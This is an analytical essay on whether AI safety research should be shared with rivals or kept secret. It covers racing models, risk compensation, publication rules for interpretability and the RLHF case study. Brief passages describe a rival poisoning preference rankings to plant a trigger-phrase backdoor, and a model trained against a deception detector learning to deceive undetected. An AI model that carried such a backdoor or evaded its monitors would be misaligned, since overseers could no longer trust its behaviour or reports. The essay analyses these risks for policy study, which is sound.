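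Let p be the probability that the rival deploys advanced AI first. The probability of a catastrophic accident is r if the rival deploys first and l if the leader does. An accident costs the leader C, and a rival's win without an accident costs it V. The leader's expected loss is then:

p[rC + (1 − r)V] + (1 − p)lC

Now suppose that sharing a technique reduces the rival's accident risk by d but raises its chance of deploying first by e. Putting r − d in place of r, and p + e in place of p, and then comparing the two losses gives the condition for sharing:

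pd(C − V) > e[(r − d)C + (1 − r + d)V − lC]

The left side is the benefit of making a rival's win safer. The bracketed term on the right is how much worse the outcome is, after sharing, if the rival deploys first instead of the leader.

If p = 0.3, r = 0.2, l = 0.1, d = 0.05, C = 100 and V = 30, the left side is 0.3 × 0.05 × 70, or 1.05, and the bracket is 15 + 25.5 − 10, or 30.5. So sharing is worthwhile if e is below 1.05/30.5, or about 3.4 percentage points. The leader should share if doing so raises the rival's chance of deploying first from 30% to 33%, but not if sharing raises it to 34%.

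The answer changes greatly with V:

| Cost of a rival's accident-free win (V) | Largest acceptable rise in the rival's chance of deploying first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 percentage points |
| 30 | 3.4 percentage points |
| 60 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 100 | none |

Two people can therefore agree about the technique, the risk of accidents and the state of the race, but still disagree about sharing. Someone who thinks the main danger is human extinction, and that it hardly matters which country builds safe AI first, will put V close to 0 and share almost anything. Someone who expects the rival to impose a permanent dictatorship may think V is nearly as large as C, and so see almost no benefit in making the rival's AI safer. Only the ratio of V to C matters here, so doubling both doesn't change the decision.

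Among close allies, V could be negative, because each would gain from the other's success. In the example, if V is below about −6, the leader should share no matter how much sharing helps the ally deploy first.

People also disagree about d and e. A training method that makes a model much more dependable could have a large d but also a large e, because customers and armies would find the model more useful. A better plan for responding to incidents might reduce the risk only a little but give the rival almost no advantage. Blomquist and colleagues suggest selective disclosure or trusted intermediaries, which would spread the main safety methods while protecting sensitive technical details. This might reduce both d and e, and it is worthwhile only if the reduced values still meet the condition for sharing. If it reduced d from five percentage points to four in the example with V at 30, e would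 have to stay below about 2.7 points.

The formula leaves out much of the weakest-link argument because it counts only the first deployment. A rival that loses the race may still deploy a dangerous system later. If it always does so after the leader deploys without an accident, and its system carries the same accident risk and cost as before, sharing has an additional benefit of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 100, or 3.15, which is three times the original benefit. With V at 30, the largest acceptable e rises from 3.4 to about 25 percentage points. The case for sharing is therefore much stronger if careless latecomers remain dangerous than if only the first deployment matters.

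### Why a winner-takes-all race favours secrecy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race in which the first powerful AI system determines the outcome for everyone. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and another team's safe win at 1 − h, where h measures hostility between teams.

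Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by G. If the leader chooses care s, the rival can win only by choosing care below s − G, for a payoff of just under s − G. If the rival lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − h), where h is its hostility to the leader. The rival will stay behind as long as s − G is no greater than s(1 − h), so the leader can choose care up to G/h, capped at 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and total hostility (h = 1), the leader's care can be at most 0.2. If the rival values the leader's safe win half as much as its own (h = 0.5), the leader's care can rise to 0.4.

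Adding a safety technique that one team can share with another to the original model gives a surprising result. In this example, G stays at 0.2 and h at 0.5, and the leader finds a technique that halves how much care slows a team down.

If the leader keeps the technique secret, it can take full care. The rival could then win only by cutting its own care below 0.3, which would leave it worse off than the payoff of 0.5 it gets when the leader wins safely. If the leader shares the technique, the rival can compete without cutting its care as much. The leader must then reduce its own care to 0.8 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 20%. Sharing makes the world less safe here even though the technique adds nothing to either team's skill. In both cases, disaster is still less likely than it is without the technique, when the chance is 60%.

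This is a real argument for secrecy, but it depends on the leader being certain to win. In that case the rival never deploys anything, so making its system safer has no direct benefit. The rival's level of care does matter if the teams don't know who is ahead, since the rival may win, or if the loser can deploy a dangerous system later. The model leaves out both situations, where supporters of sharing expect to gain the most.

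Bostrom reports that in this model, more transparency about capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average, even if it reveals nothing useful for building AI. Teams that learn they are close together have more reason to cut corners on safety. Sharing a method for testing AI may therefore be safer than sharing the scores it produces, although Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities would also help governments and the public prepare.

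### When better safety makes developers bolder

Risk compensation is the main objection to sharing, and it can apply even when nobody is racing. Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the public-goods paper, has worked with Eoghan Stafford, Nicholas Emery-Xu and other colleagues on models of the trade-off between safety and performance. In these models, a developer can use a better safety technique to reduce its risk, or to build a more powerful system at much the same risk as before.

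A simple example with one developer shows how the total risk could even rise. Suppose the developer gains 6√x from a system with performance x, so each further improvement is worth less than the last. Each unit of x also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, in which the developer would lose 100. The developer's expected payoff is 6√x − x, which is highest when x is 9, so it accepts a 9% chance of disaster.

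A new technique then halves the danger of each unit of performance. If the developer kept performance at 9, the risk would fall to 4.5%. But its expected payoff is now 6√x − x/2, which is highest when performance, x, is 36, so it raises performance to that level and the risk rises to 18%. The developer's expected payoff doubles from 9 to 18. Its neighbours are worse off if they share the harm from a disaster but receive none of the gains.

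If a technique halves the danger of each unit of performance, total risk rises only if the developer more than doubles performance. Whether the developer does so depends on how valuable the extra performance is and whether it is achievable. Suppose a chip shortage limits x to 12. The developer will then choose 12 instead of 36, and the technique will reduce the risk from 9% to 6%.

Supporters of sharing can argue that fear of accidents is often not the main limit on AI development. If a rival is already building the most powerful systems that its chips, money and engineers allow, a better safety technique is unlikely to speed it up. This argument doesn't work for a government that has a powerful system ready and is only waiting until it trusts the system enough to use it.

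Safety research can make developers more cautious as well as bolder. A developer that underestimates its system's risks may slow down after a better evaluation reveals a dangerous behaviour. If the system proves safer than expected, the developer may speed up, but with better reason. An evaluation that misses dangers could make the developer overconfident.

Another reply is that risk compensation affects the leader too. If a better technique makes a rival so reckless that the world becomes less safe, it might do the same to the leader, and then the leader shouldn't adopt it either. Anyone who defends using the technique but withholding it has to explain why the leader would respond more cautiously. The leader might have stricter regulators or a longer lead, but its confidence that it is more responsible isn't enough.

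Rivals could also try to reduce the pressure to take risks. Bostrom suggests joint research, pledges of collaboration and cross-holdings of stock, so that each developer gains something if another succeeds. In the race model, this reduces h and lets the leader be more careful. Sharing safety research could help build trust, although a few published papers won't be enough to reassure a state that expects its rival to use AI against it.

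Risk compensation makes the leader's threshold stricter. In the earlier calculation, sharing reduced the rival's accident risk by five percentage points, and the leader could accept a rise of 3.4 points in the rival's chance of deploying first. If bolder behaviour cancels three of those five points, the acceptable rise falls to about 1.3. The rival may also deploy sooner because it feels safer, which raises e. If it becomes so bold that its accident risk doesn't fall, the leader gains nothing from sharing and may lose the race.

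## The case for deciding technique by technique

People who want to decide technique by technique think safety research is too varied for a single rule about secrecy. For example, a rival could do far more with a new training method than with a shared definition of an AI accident. Supporters of this approach would look at what each result could be used for, then publish most of the research and hold back a small part.

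### Publication rules for interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability debated such a policy in 2023, after several people worried that the field's findings could help developers build more capable AI. The central proposal was to decide who should see a result by comparing how much it would advance alignment with how much it would advance capability.

Foundational insights into how neural networks work would get the most caution, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. Detection methods seem less risky, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect whether a concept is present. The safest results add one more example to a known finding, such as another circuit (a group of connected parts of a network that together perform a task).

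A researcher with a worrying result could share it in steps, starting with a private draft for a few trusted colleagues, then a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, then a public preprint, and then a major conference. Each step reaches more people, and probably a smaller share of them work on safety. This policy chooses an audience for each result, whereas Soares's closed network would fix one for the whole field. The steps can fail to limit the audience, though, because a forum post that spreads on social media may reach as many people as a conference paper.

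Supporters of the policy wanted researchers to be cautious by default, because publication can't be undone. Waiting also has drawbacks, since newcomers and people without connections never see private drafts, and authors check their work more carefully when strangers will read it. But most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from sharing work with a small community working on similar problems, and a draft or forum post can reach many of them. Wider publication mainly brings recruits, citations and academic respectability, so the harm a restriction does depends on how badly the field needs to grow.

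Some participants would have published almost everything. One argued that so many fewer people work on interpretability than on capability that publishing must be good for relative progress. Supporters of withholding draw the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Suppose a paper saves 10 person-years of work in a field of 100 interpretability researchers and 50 person-years in a field of 10,000 capability researchers. Capability gets five times as much help, but the paper moves interpretability forward by about five weeks and capability by less than two days. If what matters is how far safety has come by the time powerful AI arrives, the paper is probably worth publishing. If the remaining safety work can't be sped up, as in Soares's example of the 25-year pieces, advancing capability by even two days may be a loss.

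A deeper objection was that alignment and capability depend on the same understanding. One researcher guessed that proper alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write an ordinary program by hand that worked about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who understood that much could presumably design a better model too. On this view, today's interpretability papers are safe to publish only because they don't achieve much.

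Deciding technique by technique makes sense only if techniques differ in how much they advance capability relative to safety. If that ratio were the same for every result, the field should publish everything or nothing. There is some evidence that it varies. Several ways of making networks easier to understand, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck or dividing the network into modules, tend to make them worse at their tasks, while tools for steering a model may improve both its safety and its usefulness. But this evidence comes from an immature field, and the ratios could converge as the tools improve.

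The participants also disagreed about results that would make models more efficient and easier to understand. Such models might be safer than equally capable ones built by trial and error. But developers could quickly modify the new design in ways that made it hard to understand again, and people may not understand how a system behaves even if they understand its parts.

Others thought the debate focused too much on publication. They argued that if a result is too dangerous to publish, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. Choosing safer projects avoids the drawbacks of secrecy, but researchers must choose before they know what they will find. One participant accepted that risky work could be worthwhile if it helped more cautious developers compete, but wanted the people doing it to have no financial stake in the results.

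### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues take a similar approach to cooperation between rival states, which they define to include joint research and separate work towards agreed goals. They identify four risks. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or advance the rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, for instance if estimating the danger of AI cyberattacks requires studying a country's digital infrastructure in detail. It could also give a rival an opening to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

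They then consider how these risks apply to four areas of research:

| Area | Advancing AI everywhere | Advancing the rival | Exposing secrets | Creating openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, unless a check uncovers new properties of a system | Unlikely, if checks cover only facts known to all parties | Possible, if the work requires details of chips or data centres | Possible, if a rival hides a way to fake compliance |
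| Protocols | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Unlikely, if all parties share that knowledge | Unlikely, if they avoid security topics | Little direct harm, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools can serve any AI research | Possible, though sharing makes a rival's progress easier to notice | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Possible, through backdoors or misuse of computing power |
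| Evaluations | Only indirectly, if developers compete for higher scores | Possible, through elicitation techniques | Possible for tests of cyberattack skills, unlikely for tests of bias | Limited for shared test questions, greater for joint testing of models |

Verification and protocols are the easier areas. Verification here means confirming or refuting a claim someone has already made. For example, checking a claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset is different from finding out what the model was trained on. Similarly, inspectors could confirm how much computing power a training run used without learning the training method.

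Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory using certified sensors. The treaty fixed the sensors' resolution in advance, which limited what the visitors could learn. AI inspectors would be harder to limit in this way, because someone who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how its owners protect it.

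A rival that helps develop a verification method could build in a flaw that lets it cheat later. The paper suggests developing such methods in public and paying people who find flaws. Keeping the work within a small trusted group would make a hidden flaw harder to find, so in this case openness protects against the rival.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or criteria for judging a company's safety plan. They mostly record what all parties already know, so there is little to leak. The main problem is political, because governments and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour them. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese misuse of standard-setting has been uncommon.

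Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to decide on, partly because they can give a rival tools it can use directly. A shared computing cluster that runs safety experiments could also train a harmful system. Evaluations raise a concern about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The phrase helps testers see more of what a model can do, but according to the paper it now also appears in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous capability also lets anyone who wants that capability measure their progress.

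Each of the four areas is broad. A test for biased answers carries little risk, for example, while a test of a model's hacking skill may reveal a great deal. Bucknall and colleagues consider basic research on what makes an evaluation reliable less likely to leak secrets about current systems. They don't advise rivals to avoid infrastructure or evaluations altogether, and the differences within each area suggest that a ban on either would be too crude.

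Bucknall and colleagues don't rate RLHF or interpretability as areas for cooperation, and they leave the specific benefits of cooperation in each area to future work. The second omission matters more, because a low risk and a low benefit can have the same cause. A rival can't learn anything dangerous from a protocol that only records what both sides already know, but it can't learn a new safety technique from it either. Such a protocol could still help if it led both sides to do what they already knew they should. A government can therefore use the assessment to find where cooperation is least risky, but it needs separate evidence about where cooperation would prevent the most accidents.

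Rivals can also discuss subjects other than technical research. In a 2024 report cited by Bucknall and colleagues, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams consider what unofficial dialogues about advanced AI can cover without leaking sensitive information. One topic they consider is the lessons particular countries have learned from regulating AI. A government could discuss these lessons with a rival without describing any model, although the discussion would teach the rival's engineers little about building a safer one.

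### Preference training, feature tracing and detecting deception

The same four risks can help with narrower decisions. The judgements below extend Bucknall and colleagues' framework to three techniques they did not assess.

Suppose a laboratory invents a better way to train models on people's preferences, and a rival asks to see it. The method could advance AI everywhere if it makes models more useful. Sharing it would also help the rival more than the laboratory, which already has it. A written description need not expose other secrets, but the training data might, since the answers that raters reward can reveal what a company or government wants its model to do. If the two trained a model together, the rival could also supply rankings that teach it to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears.

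Withholding the data and refusing joint training would deal with the last two problems. The first two come from the method itself, so they would remain, and the laboratory would have to weigh them against the accidents the method could prevent.

A tool for tracing a model's internal features is easier to share in part. The laboratory could release the software and demonstrate it on a model whose weights are already public, so nobody would need access to private ones. It could withhold what the tool had revealed about its own product, such as which features make the model refuse dangerous requests. A rival might still use the tool to improve its own models, so the laboratory would need some evidence of how much such tools speed up development. If they mostly help researchers find faults, the case for sharing is strong.

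A deception detector might read a model's activations and estimate whether the model believes what it is writing. The detector doesn't make the model better at any task, so it seems unlikely to advance capabilities much. But if a developer penalises a model whenever the detector flags deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. A rival could train a model this way by accident, or do it on purpose and present the clean results as proof that its system is safe.

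The laboratory could share one detector and keep others in reserve to check models that pass the shared one. This protects the reserve detectors, but a rival that knew only the shared detector might trust it too much unless the laboratory also disclosed that detector's known failures.

The framework lacks a separate question about risk compensation and needs one. A government with the detector could tell when its AI was deceiving it, so it might deploy the AI more boldly even though the AI had gained no new ability.

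### Who decides

In the 2023 debate, researchers who were unsure whether to publish were advised to ask someone more senior. But the senior people disagreed, so the answer a junior researcher got could depend on whom they asked. One would have published nearly all interpretability research. Another admired a well-known series of papers on the inner workings of language models but thought publishing it had probably been harmful.

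Researchers and companies also have personal reasons to favor publishing or secrecy. An academic needs papers to get a job, so she may underestimate the danger of publishing. A company that profits from keeping a technique secret has the opposite bias. An outside reviewer who understood the work could correct for both.

Another problem is that many groups decide separately, and any one of them can publish a result the others withhold. Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same dangerous result, and each has an 80% chance of correctly deciding to withhold it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the result will probably become public even though each laboratory is usually right. In practice their decisions won't be fully independent, and shared guidance would make the problem smaller. A shared reviewer would reduce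 it further, but that person's mistakes would affect every laboratory.

### Can researchers foresee how others will use a result?

Interpretability research might improve capabilities in three ways, some easier to predict than others. A change that makes a network easier to understand might directly improve its performance, which researchers could measure before publishing. A tool might help engineers develop models faster, which researchers could estimate by letting a few engineers try it. A finding might give someone else an idea for a new architecture, which researchers can't test for in advance.

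One of the sceptics in 2023 expected that people often wouldn't learn until years after publication which insights had helped capability more than safety. He compared the problem to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for building reactors and a part for building bombs.

Some researchers responded by proposing to ask only whether a result would directly help someone working on capability. They would ignore indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field or making a basic discovery that somebody later builds on, because they thought that trying to predict these would paralyse researchers and achieve little. A related suggestion was to withhold a result only when its author can think of a specific harmful use. For example, a physicist has a reason to keep a measurement private if she sees how it could help to build a bomb, but not if she just has a vague feeling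 that physics can be dangerous.

These rules are practical and would catch a method that plainly makes models better, but they would miss unexpected uses, which may do most of the harm. A few results have far larger effects than the rest, so a researcher who has safely published five minor findings has learned little about whether a major one would be safe. The rules work best for tools and training methods, whose purpose is clear, and worst for foundational insights. That supports publishing foundational work more slowly by default, after a few outsiders from different fields have read the draft and looked for uses its authors missed.

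### Does every case end in publication?

If dangerous results are rare, most of the results a reviewer withholds will probably be harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 results are dangerous, and a reviewer withholds 7 of them along with 10% of the 990 harmless ones. The reviewer then withholds 106 results, of which 99, or about 93%, were safe to publish.

Researchers whose results are withheld will complain, and mostly they will be right. Withholding the results that really were dangerous provides little visible evidence for the policy, because the harm didn't happen. If the reviewer responds to the complaints by approving anything without an obvious harmful use, the policy may turn into publishing everything without anyone having decided that it should.

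The policy can still do more good than harm despite its high rate of false alarms. If every result has the same benefit, and withholding a result removes all of its benefit and harm, the policy is worthwhile when a dangerous result does more than about 15 times as much harm as an ordinary result does good (106/7). That much harm seems possible from a finding that could substantially speed up the most capable AI, but not from a slightly better probe. The reviewer could therefore skip the probes and spend the time on foundational insights and general training methods, where the rare harmful result is likely to be worst.

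Fixing these categories in advance would also make it harder for the policy to drift. A laboratory could decide now to publish new examples of known findings without review and to send every general training method to an outside reviewer. It would still judge individual results, but a researcher eager to publish could not choose the standard after seeing the result. Nearly everything might still get published, which would be a good outcome if most safety research is harmless. The policy would have failed only if the reviewer approved the few results it was meant to stop. Outsiders could check part of this some years later by examining how people had used the approved papers.

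## How much training on human feedback sped up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is old enough for outsiders to check its effects. Researchers worried about AI safety developed it in the open from 2017, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success. It is the field's best-documented case of safety research also advancing AI capabilities, although people still disagree by a factor of ten or more about how large the effect was.

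### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. By 2017 it had done best on tasks with a built-in reward, such as the score in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that nobody knows how to write down as a score. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the system. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

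The method took several years to reach language models. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, recalls that a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first language project in 2019, and the resulting paper already used many of today's standard terms, according to Lambert. Researchers then applied RLHF to summarising and to answering questions from web pages, and in 2022 they used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in general. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

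### What the training changed

The small InstructGPT that contractors preferred to GPT-3 had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, at least for the tasks that OpenAI's customers submitted.

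The small model did not have more knowledge than the large one. In one of the paper's examples, a user shows the model a few lines of code and asks what a certain list is for. GPT-3 answered this about half the time, but in the attempt the paper shows, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. The largest InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly.

OpenAI tested the difference between knowledge and usefulness more directly on GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. Some individual scores changed more. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Following instructions probably matters least on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI did not make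 the same comparison for written answers, because its way of collecting them probably favoured the RLHF model.

RLHF therefore seems to have left GPT-4's knowledge roughly unchanged. But a model that answers every time can do more for its user than one that answers half the time, so the gain in usefulness still counts as a capability externality. Soares worries about a different externality, which would come from a better understanding of how networks work.

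### Christiano's defence

In early 2023 Christiano defended his decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He had wanted to study more ambitious alignment methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges the result. These methods also learn from human judgements that are expensive to collect. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought such training was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems, such as how to judge an action whose consequences people can't foresee. He argues that people will struggle to make progress on those problems, or to persuade anyone that they are real, until someone has built the simple version and watched it fail.

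He thinks the side effect was small. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). In his view, training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and cruder fixes can deal with many obvious faults. As RLHF became more commercially valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it.

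Christiano adds that holding back useful AI could backfire, because if models seem less capable than they are, people invest less for a while, then discover their mistake and rush to catch up. One commenter replied that those people could instead agree not to rush.

The argument against his work that he finds most compelling is that it may have done less good than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Alignment researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale. If the work did less good, even a small acceleration of AI is harder to justify.

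### Ten billion dollars and two weeks

A critic in the comments thought Christiano had badly underestimated the effect. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI.

Pressed for details, the critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought this total varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. That makes $50 billion to $125 billion dependent on products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

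Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment, but once he saw the total, he accepted the $10 billion, an increase of 2 to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

He gave no formula, but a simple one produces similar numbers. Suppose 1% more investment speeds up progress by 0.4%, because extra money achieves less than the money already being spent. A 2% increase for a year then gains 52 × 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.4 weeks, and a 5% increase gains about one week. If the increase lasts two years, the gain is between 0.8 and 2.1 weeks.

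Allowing for everything else, Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both accepted the $10 billion figure, but the critic thought the new money would go to AGI research more directly than most AI spending does, so each dollar would count three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes the critic's entire range. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

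Another commenter thought the investment total was too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined. The $10 billion would be 20% of that, making the effect several times larger. But the critic had defended the $10 billion as a share of his own total, so a smaller total would also weaken the case for that figure.

These estimates are for ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one of its ingredients. The critic gave RLHF at least half of the credit. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on well-written dialogues would have had much the same effect. The table shows how the two disagreements combine, using 10% to stand for a view like Christiano's:

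| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | If ChatGPT brought AGI 2 weeks closer | If ChatGPT brought AGI 12 weeks closer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 days | 8.4 days |
| 50% | 7 days | 42 days |

The largest figure is 30 times the smallest because estimates of ChatGPT's effect differ by a factor of six and estimates of RLHF's share differ by a factor of five. Resolving either disagreement would still leave at least a fivefold range.

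Comparing two versions of GPT-3.5 gives some evidence of how much RLHF contributed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano called the difference modest. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models. It also mostly reflects ordinary use, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the worst thing it will write when a user provokes it.

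The critic saw this problem in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile towards some users in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed careless training, because the chatbot repeated itself in a way that better models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

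### What reasoning models inherited

Neither man's estimate included reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since late 2024, developers have trained these models largely by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check and reward, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code that passes tests. Lambert writes that this approach builds extensively on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF. He expects people to credit RLHF with leading developers to invest in reinforcement learning for large language models. If he is right, RLHF sped up AI by more than either side in 2023 allowed for.

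His own career illustrates the connection, which may incline him to emphasise it. He built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT came out, then worked on Tülu 3, the openly documented model whose creators named the new method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They first trained Tülu 3 on about a million pairs of answers ranked by preference, then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 checkable prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek also combined the two approaches in its reasoning model R1. After training R1 at length on reasoning problems, the company finished with a stage that used both checkable rewards and reward models trained on preferences.

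Much of the training setup is the same because only the source of the scores differs. Running reinforcement learning on a very large model is a hard engineering problem, and teams that had solved it for RLHF did not have to start again.

However, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't use a reward model trained on human choices, which was the new part of RLHF. It is closer to the older game-playing systems, which learned from a score. Christiano and colleagues developed their method because many goals have no such score. A researcher who knew only the work on games could have thought of rewarding a language model for correct answers, so the idea probably didn't depend on RLHF, though the engineering may have arrived sooner because of it. Leading companies don't publish full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much code or how many staff moved from one method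 to the other.

The link matters because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may add abilities that RLHF did not. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one attempt in ten to nine in ten. The model has become more reliable, but before training it already had about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts. If training also raises the success rate over 32 attempts, it has probably enabled the model to solve new problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both rates when researchers applied it directly to a model partway through its initial training. Models that did better before reinforcement learning generally also did better after it, so the method still depended on what the model had already learned.

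DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as much computing time as the initial training of its base model, and Lambert reports that this share has been growing at leading developers. If experience with RLHF brought reasoning models forward by even three months, that could matter more than everything in the table above. But it would bring AGI three months closer only if reasoning models were the bottleneck.

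### Would secrecy in 2017 have delayed anything?

RLHF clearly made AI more useful and probably helped developers build reasoning models sooner. It is a separate question whether OpenAI and DeepMind, whose researchers wrote the 2017 paper together, could have prevented this by keeping the method secret.

Keeping the research on human feedback secret could hardly have prevented ChatGPT, because OpenAI made ChatGPT and would still have had its own research. Secrecy could only have slowed down other developers. To prevent ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to skip the research or decide not to use it.

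Even there, much of the idea was already public. Christiano and colleagues list papers on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and they write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as one from 2012. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, likewise describes their work as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep neural networks. Their main contribution was to show that the approach could handle much harder tasks with a practical amount of human time. That result can be stated in one sentence, so a rumour would have revealed much of the secret.

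Competitors also had substitutes of varying quality. Ouyang and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate answers written by contractors with InstructGPT, which added reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. They preferred it 78% of the time to a version trained on FLAN and 79% of the time to one trained on T0, both public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Those two versions did only about as well as plain GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

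Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT many companies told themselves that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment", and that those that adopted RLHF early did better. This counts against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. A later alternative, direct preference optimization, trains a model on ranked pairs of answers without a reward model or reinforcement learning. But its inventors derived it in 2023 from the mathematics of RLHF, so it might not have existed if RLHF had stayed secret.

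The critic had another reason to doubt that others would soon have developed RLHF. He argued that before ChatGPT, the only capabilities-focused laboratory besides OpenAI to have set it up was Anthropic, much of whose team had come from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which used RLHF to train its dialogue system Sparrow in 2022, but DeepMind had helped to write the 2017 paper. The early users were therefore mostly people with some connection to the inventors. Perhaps other companies would have been slow to find the method on their own, or perhaps they saw no hurry to build something they could look up when they needed it.

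Christiano considers it almost inevitable that somebody would have tried the approach. This is in tension with another part of his account, since if most researchers thought it impractical before 2017, they might not have tried it for years. He argues that companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that having it early mainly helped alignment research. That holds only if somebody would have rediscovered the method before companies needed it. Suppose another company wanted to release a chatbot in early 2023. If its researchers would have worked out RLHF by 2020, secrecy would have kept the method from alignment researchers for three years without delaying the chatbot. If they would have needed until early 2025, secrecy could have delayed the chatbot by up to two years, or by much less if the company was willing to release a version trained by imitation.

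Company records could show which of these is closer to the truth. Old project proposals and code from laboratories with no ties to the 2017 team might show that someone had begun training on human comparisons before reading the paper, or had considered it and decided to wait. A lack of such evidence would be harder to interpret, because laboratories had no reason to reinvent the method once the paper was out.

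An experiment could measure how well the substitutes for RLHF worked. A developer could make three copies of one base model and spend the same amount training each, the first on written answers, the second on its own highest-rated outputs and the third with RLHF. It could then offer all three to customers and record how many kept paying for each, and how often hostile users provoked each copy into behavior that would make a company withdraw it. If the second copy did nearly as well as the third, keeping only the reinforcement learning secret would have achieved little.

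For reasoning models, the best evidence would come from a team that knew reinforcement learning from games but had never worked on RLHF. If that team needed only a few weeks longer than one with RLHF experience to get a large language model to learn from checkable tasks, then keeping RLHF secret in 2017 would hardly have delayed reasoning models either.

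## Whether interpretability has made AI systems more capable

Interpretability's effect on capability is harder to trace than RLHF's, because RLHF is a method that developers can apply directly to a model, while interpretability mostly produces knowledge about how models work. Citations are an imperfect record of that effect, since an engineer may credit an interpretability paper out of courtesy or use one without mentioning it.

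To judge a claim that interpretability made an AI system more capable, it helps to ask whether the designers credited interpretability, whether anyone measured the gain, whether a leading model used the design, and whether other people would have taken much longer to find the same thing another way. The last question matters most in deciding whether secrecy is justified.

### What an induction head does

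Most language models use the Transformer architecture, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores how relevant each earlier token is, then averages the information from those tokens, weighted by their scores.

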